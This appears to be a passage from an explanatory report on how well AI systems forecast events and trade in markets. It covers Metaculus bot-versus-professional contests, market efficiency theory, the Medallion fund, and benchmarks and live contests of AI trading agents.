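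Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which is not something governments need to know. It suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. When the institute showed prices to GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, where 1 would be perfect. A system that copies market prices can score as well as the people who set them without being able to forecast any better than they do.

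Metaculus runs a fairer contest. Its human team consists of ten professional forecasters who answer new questions each season and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The opposing team combines the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, which Metaculus selects on separate questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For an event that happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

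so a negative score means that the professionals did better.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports for Metaculus that forecasting bots averaged −1.25 against professional forecasters over 99 questions in spring 2026. A negative score means the professionals did better, and this one is roughly like giving 59.3% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 60%. A year earlier the bots averaged −20, which is like giving 49% instead of 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the spring 2026 result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better, but a large lead for the bots was unlikely. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

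The next season was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score as −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four professionals beat every bot. The change since spring was too small to distinguish from luck, so these two seasons don't show whether the bots are still catching up or have begun to level off.

AI systems did even better in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. They came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI system had won. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to the Hindustan Times. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in Astral Codex Ten.

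The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who comes first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He nonetheless changed his mind within a year and now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance. He thinks their main advantage over people is speed and capacity. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

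### What would refute the prediction

If AI only matched trained human forecasters, that would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If trained people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, a good AI system should catch up with them and then stop improving. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat a current team of superforecasters by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, with the team free to discuss and update its forecasts and to use ordinary tools. To rule out luck, AI would have to win on a set of several hundred questions or win repeatedly over several seasons.

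Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, and they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Unless both sides agree in advance how large an AI lead would count against the prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor could dismiss a narrow AI win as better calibration, while their critics could treat it as decisive.

The comparison also depends on which tools people can use. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and one at the British company Mantic treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. As in advanced chess, people who are allowed to consult the best machine can copy it, so the prediction is testable only because it limits them to simple tools.

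In July 2026 Alexander called forecasting a great test case and expected a decisive answer within two years. A lasting AI lead would settle the question. If AI levelled off near human accuracy, the result would be harder to interpret. People might already be close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be, or AI systems might have stalled because they learn from the same news and data as people.

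Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but AI has already outperformed people on some persuasion tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems shifted people's agreement with political positions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that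 speed is irrelevant in most areas. It does not refute their prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy is not against one's interests, and they had already argued that people often give to charity voluntarily. Testing the prediction would require persuading people to do something that harms them, which researchers could hardly do ethically on a large scale.

### Conditional and long-range questions

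To choose a plan using forecasts, people need to know what would happen if they followed it. This requires a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if a certain party wins the next election. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that, about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

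Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, the opposition may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, and whatever made it bad before the election may keep it bad afterwards. An opposition victory would then predict a weak economy without causing it. Researchers cannot test claims about causes in ordinary forecasting contests because history happens only once. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see how the game turns out.

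Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites, for example, the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts see these errors as a single run of bad luck, because progress in different areas of AI tends to go together. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works poorly in a field that changes so fast.

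Very little is known about how AI compares with people at forecasting years or decades ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and few researchers want to wait decades for a result. Yann Riviere, the forecaster at Mantic, believes that people are still better over longer periods, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously. Researchers could avoid the wait by removing everything an AI system knows about recent decades and asking it to forecast them. The removal would have to be complete, since even a few leaked facts could make the system's forecasts look better than they are.

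## Why better forecasts do not translate simply into market profits

Suppose an AI system correctly gives a drug company a 90% chance of winning approval for a new medicine. If the company's share price already reflects a 90% chance, trading on the forecast earns nothing. If other investors have assumed only 60%, the shares are too cheap and anyone who buys them can expect a profit. To make money, a trader needs a forecast that is better than the one built into the price by enough to cover trading costs.

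Gamblers on horse races also have to find a horse whose odds are wrong to make money. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) points out in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* that just backing the likeliest winner is not enough.

### Three forms of market efficiency

In an efficient market, prices already reflect a given body of information, so trading on it earns no excess profit. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains how competition brings this about. When traders see a sign that a share will be worth more, they buy it, which raises the price until it fully reflects the sign.

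The economist Eugene Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, distinguished three forms of the hypothesis by the information they cover:

- Weak form: prices reflect all past prices, so nobody can profit by looking for patterns in charts.
- Semi-strong form: prices also reflect everything obviously public, such as annual earnings, so reading company reports more carefully than other people doesn't help either.
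- Strong form: prices reflect private information too, so even a company's own directors could not profit from what they know.

Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. His evidence came from investors of the 1960s and earlier, and he didn't expect any form to be literally true. He also wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently judge the available information more accurately than prices reflect it. A superhuman AI trader would be such an investor.

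It is hard to tell whether such an investor exists, because every test of efficiency also tests a theory of fair returns. Investors expect a higher return for taking more risk, so a high return alone proves nothing. Researchers have to calculate the excess:

excess return = actual return − fair return for the risk

In an efficient market, the excess return, which is the actual return minus the fair return, averages zero for anyone who uses only the stated information. The actual return can be observed, but the fair return has to be estimated with a model. Suppose a trading program earns 12% a year and the model's estimate of the fair return is 9%. The extra 3 percentage points may come from mispriced shares or from taking a risk that the model leaves out.

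Some strategies carry risks that don't show up in their returns for years. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of a trader who makes steady money by selling options, which are contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out after a large price move. One crash may cost the trader more than all the earlier gains. An AI system that learned this strategy from data on a calm decade would seem to have beaten the market.

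### Why prices cannot be perfect

If prices were perfectly efficient, nobody would have a reason to study companies. Research costs money, and a trader could do just as well by looking at prices that already reflected its results. But if everyone stopped doing research, prices would no longer contain that information, and research would become profitable again. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz proved this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluding that prices must stay wrong by enough to pay for the research that corrects them.

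In their model, a share's payoff has two parts, θ and ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, while nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders buy when θ is high, which raises the price, so uninformed traders can infer something about θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in the supply of shares. Traders keep paying for information until the benefit only just covers the cost. At that point, the squared correlation between the price and θ, which would be 1 if the price revealed θ completely, is

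1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the result is about 0.89. Cutting the cost of information by four-fifths raises it to 0.98. Doubling n at the original cost, so that research reveals more of the variation in returns, raises it to 0.95.

An AI system that every investment firm could rent would make analysis cheaper and more informative. Prices would become more accurate, but the firms would gain little advantage over one another. Grossman and Stiglitz show that trading nearly stops as information becomes very precise, because traders who believe nearly the same things have little reason to trade.

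In the model, anyone can buy the information at the same cost, and each trader is too small to move the price. A firm with exclusive use of a much better AI system would not fit either assumption. It could trade in small amounts to avoid revealing what it knew. The argument therefore applies better to a market where the technology has already spread than to the period when the first firm is ahead.

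### Efficient relative to whom

Economists often say that ordinary investors cannot beat the market. Yudkowsky thinks this is roughly right but depends on the investor. A market is efficient relative to a reasoner if that reasoner cannot predict which way its prices are wrong, even if a better reasoner could.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about chess. When Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, makes a move that looks bad, an amateur should assume she has missed something, but the chess program Stockfish can find his real mistakes. Similarly, most fund managers' failure to find errors in share prices doesn't show that a machine couldn't find any.

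This is a sound reason not to treat market efficiency as a law of nature, but it doesn't show how large the remaining errors are. Trading also differs from chess because buying an underpriced share pushes its price up, which reduces the profit left to make, while Stockfish can use the same winning idea in a thousand games without changing chess. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that each piece of knowledge is worth only a limited amount of money.

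In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky calls markets "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to disappear once enough people expect it to continue. US share prices, for example, used to behave differently on Fridays and Mondays, but he writes that the difference disappeared after it became public. Nine heads in a row suggest that a coin favours heads, but nine rises in a row are a less reliable guide to a share's next move because other investors have seen them too.

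A market pattern disappears because traders act on it, so one that only a single machine can detect may last. But the machine's own trades will gradually erase it, and other firms may detect it once they have similar machines. The machine's profits therefore depend on its lead over the second-best trader, who may also be using AI.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections to the general claim. One said that the prices of two Google shares will keep moving together no matter how many people notice, because nobody can profit by separating them. Another said that an event can stay predictable even when prices don't. If everyone knows that a coin has a 91% chance of landing heads, a contract that pays a dollar for heads will cost about 91 cents, so betting on the coin is no longer profitable even though it is still biased.

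Some pricing errors persist even though they are well known. In horse racing, bets on favourites tend to return more than bets on outsiders. According to *Parallax and Tax* (2019), a theoretical study, professional gamblers correct only part of this error because they pay fees. If a bet is worth 52 cents and costs 50, a fee of 3 cents turns the expected profit into a loss. House prices can also stay too high, because an investor who thinks a house is overpriced has no practical way to bet against it. A better forecaster would recognise more of these errors without being able to profit from them.

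### How small advantages add up

A trader does not need to be right much more often than chance. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published an approximation that shows why:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets)

Skill is the correlation between a trader's forecasts and what happens. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to known investment styles would have earned. The information ratio is a trader's average yearly alpha divided by how much that alpha typically varies from year to year, so a higher ratio means a more reliable profit.

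A simple betting example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a program makes even bets of $1 and is right 51% of the time, which corresponds to a skill of 0.02. It gains 2 cents per bet on average, while luck moves each result by about a dollar. Over a year of 10,000 bets, its expected gain is $200. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, so luck typically moves the total by only $1 × √10,000, or $100. The information ratio is therefore 200/100 = 2, and the program would lose money in only about one year in 44.

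An expert on world politics has far fewer chances to bet. With 25 independent bets a year on elections and central-bank decisions, she would need a skill of 0.4 to reach the same ratio, which means being right 70% of the time at even odds. A machine that can follow thousands of shares could therefore make a more reliable profit than a much better forecaster of large events. For the same reason, one famous success is weak evidence of an investor's skill. John Paulson made billions by predicting the US mortgage crisis of 2007 and later lost heavily.

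The result of Grinold's formula depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of 0.01, luck moves the total by about $1,005 instead of $100. The information ratio falls from 2 to 0.2, and the program loses money in roughly four years out of ten. Making more bets would hardly help, because the bets share a risk that does not cancel out.

Competition can create this shared risk. Yudkowsky describes hedge funds that buy two shares because their prices have tended to move in opposite directions. When one fund has to sell, both prices fall, which forces other funds to sell too. If many firms used similar AI systems, their bets could look independent in past data and still fail on the same day.

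### How much money a forecast can use

Grinold's formula ignores the effect of a trade on the price. This effect limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can use before its own trades remove the profit. Traders have found that the price typically moves with the square root of the size of a trade, which gives a simple model:

profit = Q(α − Yσ√(Q/V))

Q is the amount traded, and V is the total value of trading in the share in a day; σ is the share's typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant, usually close to 1. Here α is the price move the trader expects from a single trade, not the yearly alpha in Grinold's formula. The second term in the brackets is the cost of pushing up the price while buying.

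Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by 0.5%. The share typically moves by 2% a day, $1 billion of it changes hands daily, and Y = 1.

| Amount traded | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | $4,400 |
| $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33% | $46,000 |
| $50 million | 0.45% | $26,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$132,000 |

The best trade is about $28 million and earns about $46,000. A trader with unlimited money and a correct forecast could not do better in this model, and one who traded more than $62.5 million would lose money. In general, the most profitable amount is

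Q = V(2α/(3Yσ))²

At the best trade size, Q, the cost of moving the price uses up two-thirds of the expected gain, leaving a profit of Qα/3. Since Q grows with the square of α, the profit grows with the cube of α. Doubling α from 0.5% to 1% raises the best trade to $111 million and multiplies the profit by eight, to about $370,000.

The best argument in this model for taking superhuman trading seriously is that profit grows with the cube of α, so a modest gain in foresight is worth a great deal. But this growth cannot continue for long. At an α of 4%, the formula gives an optimal trade of almost $1.8 billion in a share with only $1 billion of daily trading, which is not feasible. Other traders also notice larger trades and react to them, which moves prices and shrinks α.

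### The Medallion fund

The best-known human example of trading on many small advantages is Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. The mathematician James Simons founded the firm and hired mathematicians and computer scientists instead of economists. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after.

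Medallion's computers search past prices for patterns that predict the next few hours or days. The economist Arnold Kling reports in his Econlib review of Zuckerman's book that some of the firm's statisticians said its bets worked between 50% and 51% of the time after trading costs. Grinold's formula implies that such a small advantage could produce very reliable profits if the fund made enough bets.

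These profits seem to contradict even the weak form of market efficiency. Kling is more cautious and compares successful funds to the winners of a coin-flipping tournament. If 1,024 people each flip a coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads, so someone can have an outstanding record without any skill.

Luck could reasonably explain a fund that narrowly beats the market for ten years, but it is a poor explanation for Medallion. Only about one in a million people who flip a coin 20 times will get all heads, and there are far fewer than a million hedge funds. Medallion's returns were also often above 50%, far ahead of the market. Outsiders can't check every figure, but the reported record would have to be badly wrong for luck to explain it.

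Some of Medallion's advantage may not have come from prediction. The fund held contracts called basket options for more than a year so that its investors could pay the lower tax rate on long-term gains, although many of the trades inside them lasted only days or hours. According to Zuckerman, the US tax authority said that Simons and other executives had underpaid by $6.8 billion. They settled in 2021. Kling points out that some trades could have been worthwhile after tax for Renaissance but not for its competitors. That might have left Medallion with less competition, though lower taxes cannot explain its high returns before tax.

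Medallion also earns money by providing a service to investors who need to trade quickly. When an index fund has to buy a large number of shares quickly, its purchases temporarily push up the price. A short-term trader can sell shares to the fund and buy them back when the price falls. The fund then pays less than it would have without the trader. The total income from this service depends on how much other people need to trade, so a more intelligent machine could take a larger share from competitors without increasing the total much.

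Renaissance closed its Medallion fund to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by the mid-2000s. Since then, the fund has mostly invested for the firm's own staff, and Renaissance has kept it at around $10 billion by paying out profits. The firm also runs much larger funds for outsiders, but their returns have been far lower.

Medallion pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them, most likely because more money would have earned much lower returns. If its method worked with any amount of money, a fund that started with $1 billion and reinvested a return of 50% a year would have $3.3 trillion after 20 years. Medallion is therefore good evidence that people with computers can beat the market for decades, and also that even an exceptional advantage may support only a limited fund.

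### Being right and going broke

A trader who has found a real error in a price may still be unable to wait for the market to correct it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). They use "arbitrage" broadly to mean buying what is underpriced or selling what is overpriced. Most professional arbitrageurs trade with clients' money, and those clients judge them by recent results.

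Suppose a fund correctly calculates that an asset selling for $80 is worth $100. It takes $50 million from clients, borrows another $50 million and spends all of it on the asset. The price then falls to $60. The holding is now worth $75 million, so after subtracting the debt, the clients have lost half their money. They ask for what is left, the lender wants to be repaid, and the fund has to sell at $60. If the price reaches $100 a year later, the forecast was right, but the fund no longer exists. If it had been able to wait, its clients would have made a 50% profit.

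Money leaves such funds just when the pricing error, and therefore the potential profit, is largest. This helps explain why large errors can persist even when skilled traders know about them. A more accurate AI system would face the same problem if it depended on nervous clients or lenders. Medallion is less exposed because its investors are mostly insiders and it holds positions only briefly.

Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee survival, even for a trader with no clients. Song and Jain (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, built a theoretical model of traditional investors and AI investors who predict the future more accurately. They found that the AI investors do not always beat the market in the long run and may even die out, depending on the market's characteristics. Because the model simplifies the economy, it shows that these outcomes are possible but not how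 likely they are.

An investor with better forecasts can still lose almost all her money by betting too much. Suppose she knows she has a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet. She starts with $100, plays 100 times and wins 60 times, as expected. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time, she ends with about $750. If she stakes half each time, she ends with about $3, even though her forecast was just as good. A generally intelligent system would presumably know how much to stake. One that is superhuman only at predicting prices might not, and would then need a person or another program to decide.

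### Which AI could beat the market

AI systems as a group cannot beat a market they dominate. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. If AI systems managed nearly all the money, the average AI investor would earn about the market's return before costs and slightly less after them. Some AI systems could still beat the market, but only by outperforming other investors, most of whom would also be using AI.

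A firm with a better system than its rivals could plausibly do this for years. It would probably make many small, short-lived bets, as Medallion does, and could earn billions of dollars a year.

A much larger fortune is harder to rule out. A system that found a new 0.5% opportunity every trading day in each of 1,000 shares like the one in the table would earn about $12 billion a year. If it could predict moves of 1%, it would earn about $93 billion a year, but it would have to buy $111 billion of shares a day, about 11% of all trading in them, without competitors working out what it was doing. Prices would also have to contain that many large errors, and nobody knows whether they do.

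The least plausible scenario is that an AI keeps earning the same rate of return on its reinvested winnings until it owns most of the economy. As its fortune grew, each trade would move prices further, and competitors would have more reason to copy it. To maintain its rate of return, the AI would have to keep finding larger pricing errors while its own trading made prices more accurate.

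## How AI systems have performed in real and simulated markets

Since 2025, researchers and companies have let dozens of AI models trade shares, currencies and prediction contracts, some with real money and others in simulations. Most were large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results are usually reported as raw returns, which are a poor measure of skill because a program can also make money when the whole market rises, when information about the future leaks into the test, or by luck.

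### Why raw returns mislead

An investor who put equal amounts into 56 of today's largest US companies at the start of 2020 would have gained 40.1% that year, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index gained 17.2%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses this example to show how little skill a high return requires. The list did well because it was chosen with hindsight. Nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would be among the largest today. Holding cash can also look like skill. If the market falls by 20%, a program that keeps half its money in cash loses only about 10%, so it beats the market without picking good shares.

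Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a strategy on past data using information that was not available at the time. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that language models are especially prone to it because their training data includes information about the past, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In a trading test, such recall could be mistaken for an ability to predict prices.

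Programming mistakes can have the same effect. In 2023, DeMiguel and his co-authors reported in a leading finance journal that machine learning could pick mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year. Two years later, other researchers found that a coding error had given the algorithms access to future information, as Swedroe recounts in *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*. According to the investment adviser IFA, correcting the error cut the best algorithm's alpha by 1.42 percentage points a year, and it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers could find the error only because DeMiguel's team had published its code, which trading firms rarely do.

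Luck takes the longest to rule out. Researchers divide a strategy's average alpha by its standard error to get the t-statistic, and usually want this to reach 2 before they call the alpha real. For a strategy whose information ratio stays the same from year to year,

t ≈ information ratio × √years

With a ratio of 0.5, t takes 16 years to reach 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. With a ratio of 1 it takes four years, and with a ratio of 2 it takes one. To reach 2 in a two-week contest, a trader would need a ratio of about 10. Even at these ratios, bad luck would keep t below 2 about half the time, as with the biased lottery ball.

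Selective reporting makes luck look like skill. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 public trading contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor. After any of the 11, the developer of a winning model could have truthfully advertised its profit. If eight models each have an even chance of making money and their results are independent, at least one will make money in 255 of 256 contests on average.

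### Three replayed markets

Wang built a benchmark called rta-bench-1 to avoid these errors and described it in a November 2026 preprint. It replays three periods in the US stock market: a rally from January to November 2026, the long decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, a program gives an AI model recent prices and up to three headlines for each of 56 large companies. The model replies with its orders, and the program fills them at the next morning's opening price after adding trading costs. The model can hold up to ten shares and cannot bet on falling prices.

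Wang tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in 91 runs. In "blind" runs, codes replace the company names and day numbers replace the dates, so the model is less likely to recognise the period. The table gives the range of the six models' average returns in these blind runs. The trend-following rule, a textbook method, buys shares whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average.

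| Period | S&P 500 fund | Six AI models | Trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022 decline | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half their money out of shares on average. In 2020 they moved in and out of shares at the wrong times. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% when it hit bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The trend-following rule's success doesn't prove that it will keep working, because it was tested over only three periods and on companies that stayed large, which favours any method that holds on to winners.

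None of the 91 runs produced a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. But a single run covers only about a year, so its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, and a model with a true alpha of 5% a year would usually go undetected. The average alpha over all runs, which is estimated more precisely, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This makes even a small advantage shared by the six models unlikely.

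Wang also checked the 9,101 individual decisions to buy or sell. For each one, a program calculated what the same trade would have earned with a random company from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. A model with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the AI models ranked at the 54th. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would largely reflect luck.

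The most instructive result comes from a simple trading rule that uses no AI. The rule is to buy a share for one day after a headline reports that the company has beaten profit forecasts or raised its outlook, and to bet against the share after equivalent bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade in 2026, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When Wang used the exact publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

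The profit had come from news that companies released after the US market closed at 4 p.m. A headline from 4:05 p.m. has the same date as that day's closing price, so a test that matches news to prices by date lets the rule buy at a price from before the news. On the 178 headlines of this kind, the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were matched by date and lost 8.3 when they were matched by publication time. Many published tests of news-based trading also match by date, so some of their profits may come from the same mistake.

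The AI models also preferred shares with good news, but this didn't help them. In a separate experiment, two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines, and did not do measurably worse when he gave them headlines about the wrong companies. By the time the models could trade, prices reflected most of the news, as Fama's semi-strong form of market efficiency predicts.

Wang's experiment did not test the AI systems most likely to succeed. It used small and mid-size models rather than their developers' most capable ones, and the models made decisions once a week without web search or other tools. It also used large US companies, where neglected information is hardest to find because so many investors study them. Prices of smaller companies respond to news more slowly. However, the models may have remembered some of what happened in 2020 and 2022, which should have helped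 them, and they still earned no measurable alpha.

### Live contests

Live trading removes look-ahead bias because models cannot have seen future prices, but most live tests have been too short to separate skill from luck. In Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 ran four two-week rounds under different rules, each time giving eight leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, $10,000 each to trade US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money.

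Some of the losses seem to have come from poor trading habits. In one of the competitions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok, which had the best result, made 158. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that models trade too often, at the wrong times and in the wrong amounts, and that they "can't really make money by themselves". He has an interest in saying so, because his company sells a system for building trading programs around these models. But his explanation is plausible, since an investor with good forecasts can still lose money by betting too much.

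The University of Hong Kong's business school let ten AI models trade currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks from April 2026, starting with $100,000 each. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) lists returns from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, but ranks Kimi, another Chinese model, first in one passage. Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, made more than 1,000 trades. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) lists Claude among the models with substantial losses and GPT as close to breaking even.

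Luck alone could explain the gap of 25 percentage points between first and last place. Ten traders with no skill would end up that far apart on average if luck typically moved each one's result by about 8 points, which is quite possible over six weeks with borrowed money. The university warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested more models for slightly longer, running 21 of them for 50 trading days between August and October 2025 with simulated orders at live prices. All 21 made money trading shares in 15 large US companies, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same weeks, so most of the models would have done better by buying an index fund. On Polymarket, a prediction market, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 58%.

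Models that did well with shares did no better than others on Polymarket. A model's return on shares was also almost unrelated to its general ability, as measured by its score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers (the correlation was 0.05).

Yu and colleagues still argue that the models were not guessing. They recalculated the returns as if every decision had taken effect days late, reasoning that a delay cannot hurt a trader who chooses at random. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2 percentage points, which suggests the models were responding to useful information there, even though most of them lost money. For shares, a two-day delay raised the average return very slightly.

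### Thousands of AI traders

The largest public record of AI trading comes from a company that ran two platforms for it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. For three weeks, an AI model traded each account in 12 "memecoins", highly speculative digital tokens often based on internet jokes. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so a model that traded frequently needed very good forecasts to break even.

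On the second platform, several hundred AI traders traded at live prices from June 2026, mostly with simulated money. By late July they had lost $148,000 before fees, so high fees do not explain their results. They made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The simulation also made their results look better by ignoring the effect of their trades on prices.

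These AI traders managed risk badly. They typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses by five, whether markets were calm or turbulent. About 43% of their positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, but almost half of those ended in a loss. When Barton and colleagues gave 416 recorded situations to several of the most advanced models, they found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of the decisions. The company behind the platforms had an incentive to publish flattering figures, which makes its account of the losses more credible.

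The memecoin accounts also show how similarly AI traders can behave. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Their owners had given them different instructions, but all of them used the same underlying model, so their bets were far from the independent ones that Grinold's formula requires.

### An AI that picked winners

In one live study, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked a leading language model every night from April 2025 to search the web for news about each company in the Russell 1000, an index of roughly 1,000 large US companies. The model scored each company from −5 to 5. The study reports that an investor who bought the 20 highest-scoring shares at the next opening and replaced them a day later would have gained about 50% in nine months, while the index gained 26%.

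Chen and Pu estimate an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, after adjusting for six known investment styles and risks, with a t-statistic of 2.46. They estimate trading costs at less than a tenth of this return. The study has no look-ahead bias because the model made each prediction before the market opened.

A t-statistic of 2.46 after nine months implies an information ratio of about 2.8. Very few investors have ever sustained a ratio that high, which is a reason to suspect that luck enlarged the result. The result also depended on the choice of 20 shares, as the alpha shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more of the model's top-ranked shares. The lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that the model had difficulty identifying shares that would do badly because companies disguise bad news. If the model tended to choose companies in one booming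 industry, the six adjustments might not have fully removed that industry's effect on returns.

Wang would have easily detected an alpha of 46%, which is more than six times the standard error of one of his runs. Both studies can still be right, because Chen and Pu's model searched the web itself and chose from far more companies, and did so every day instead of once a week. Their draft is preliminary, and they are still collecting predictions. If the advantage is as large as they estimate, another year of results should make it unmistakable.

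### An AI analyst and 3,300 mutual funds

In 2025, Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford and Miao Liu of Boston College reported that an "AI analyst" would have beaten 93% of US mutual fund managers between 1990 and 2020. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the managers of about 3,300 funds earned an average alpha of $2.8 million per fund each quarter, and that the AI would have added another $17.1 million by adjusting their portfolios. The sixfold increase in returns that Walsh describes is the added alpha relative to the managers' own, not an increase in the funds' total returns, which came mostly from the market's overall gains.

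The AI was a random forest, not a language model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The AI used 170 publicly available variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of company reports, to predict which shares would do well. At the start of each quarter, it replaced some of a fund's weaker holdings with similar but more promising shares, or with an index fund. It changed about half of each portfolio this way. At the end of the quarter, the researchers restored the manager's real portfolio and started again.

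DeHaan's team guarded against look-ahead bias by first training the model on data for 1980 to 1990, then retraining it every year as more data became available, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025). Its choices for 2005, for example, could depend only on earlier data. The model was also a random forest that was not trained on news articles, so it could not draw on reports of which companies later succeeded.

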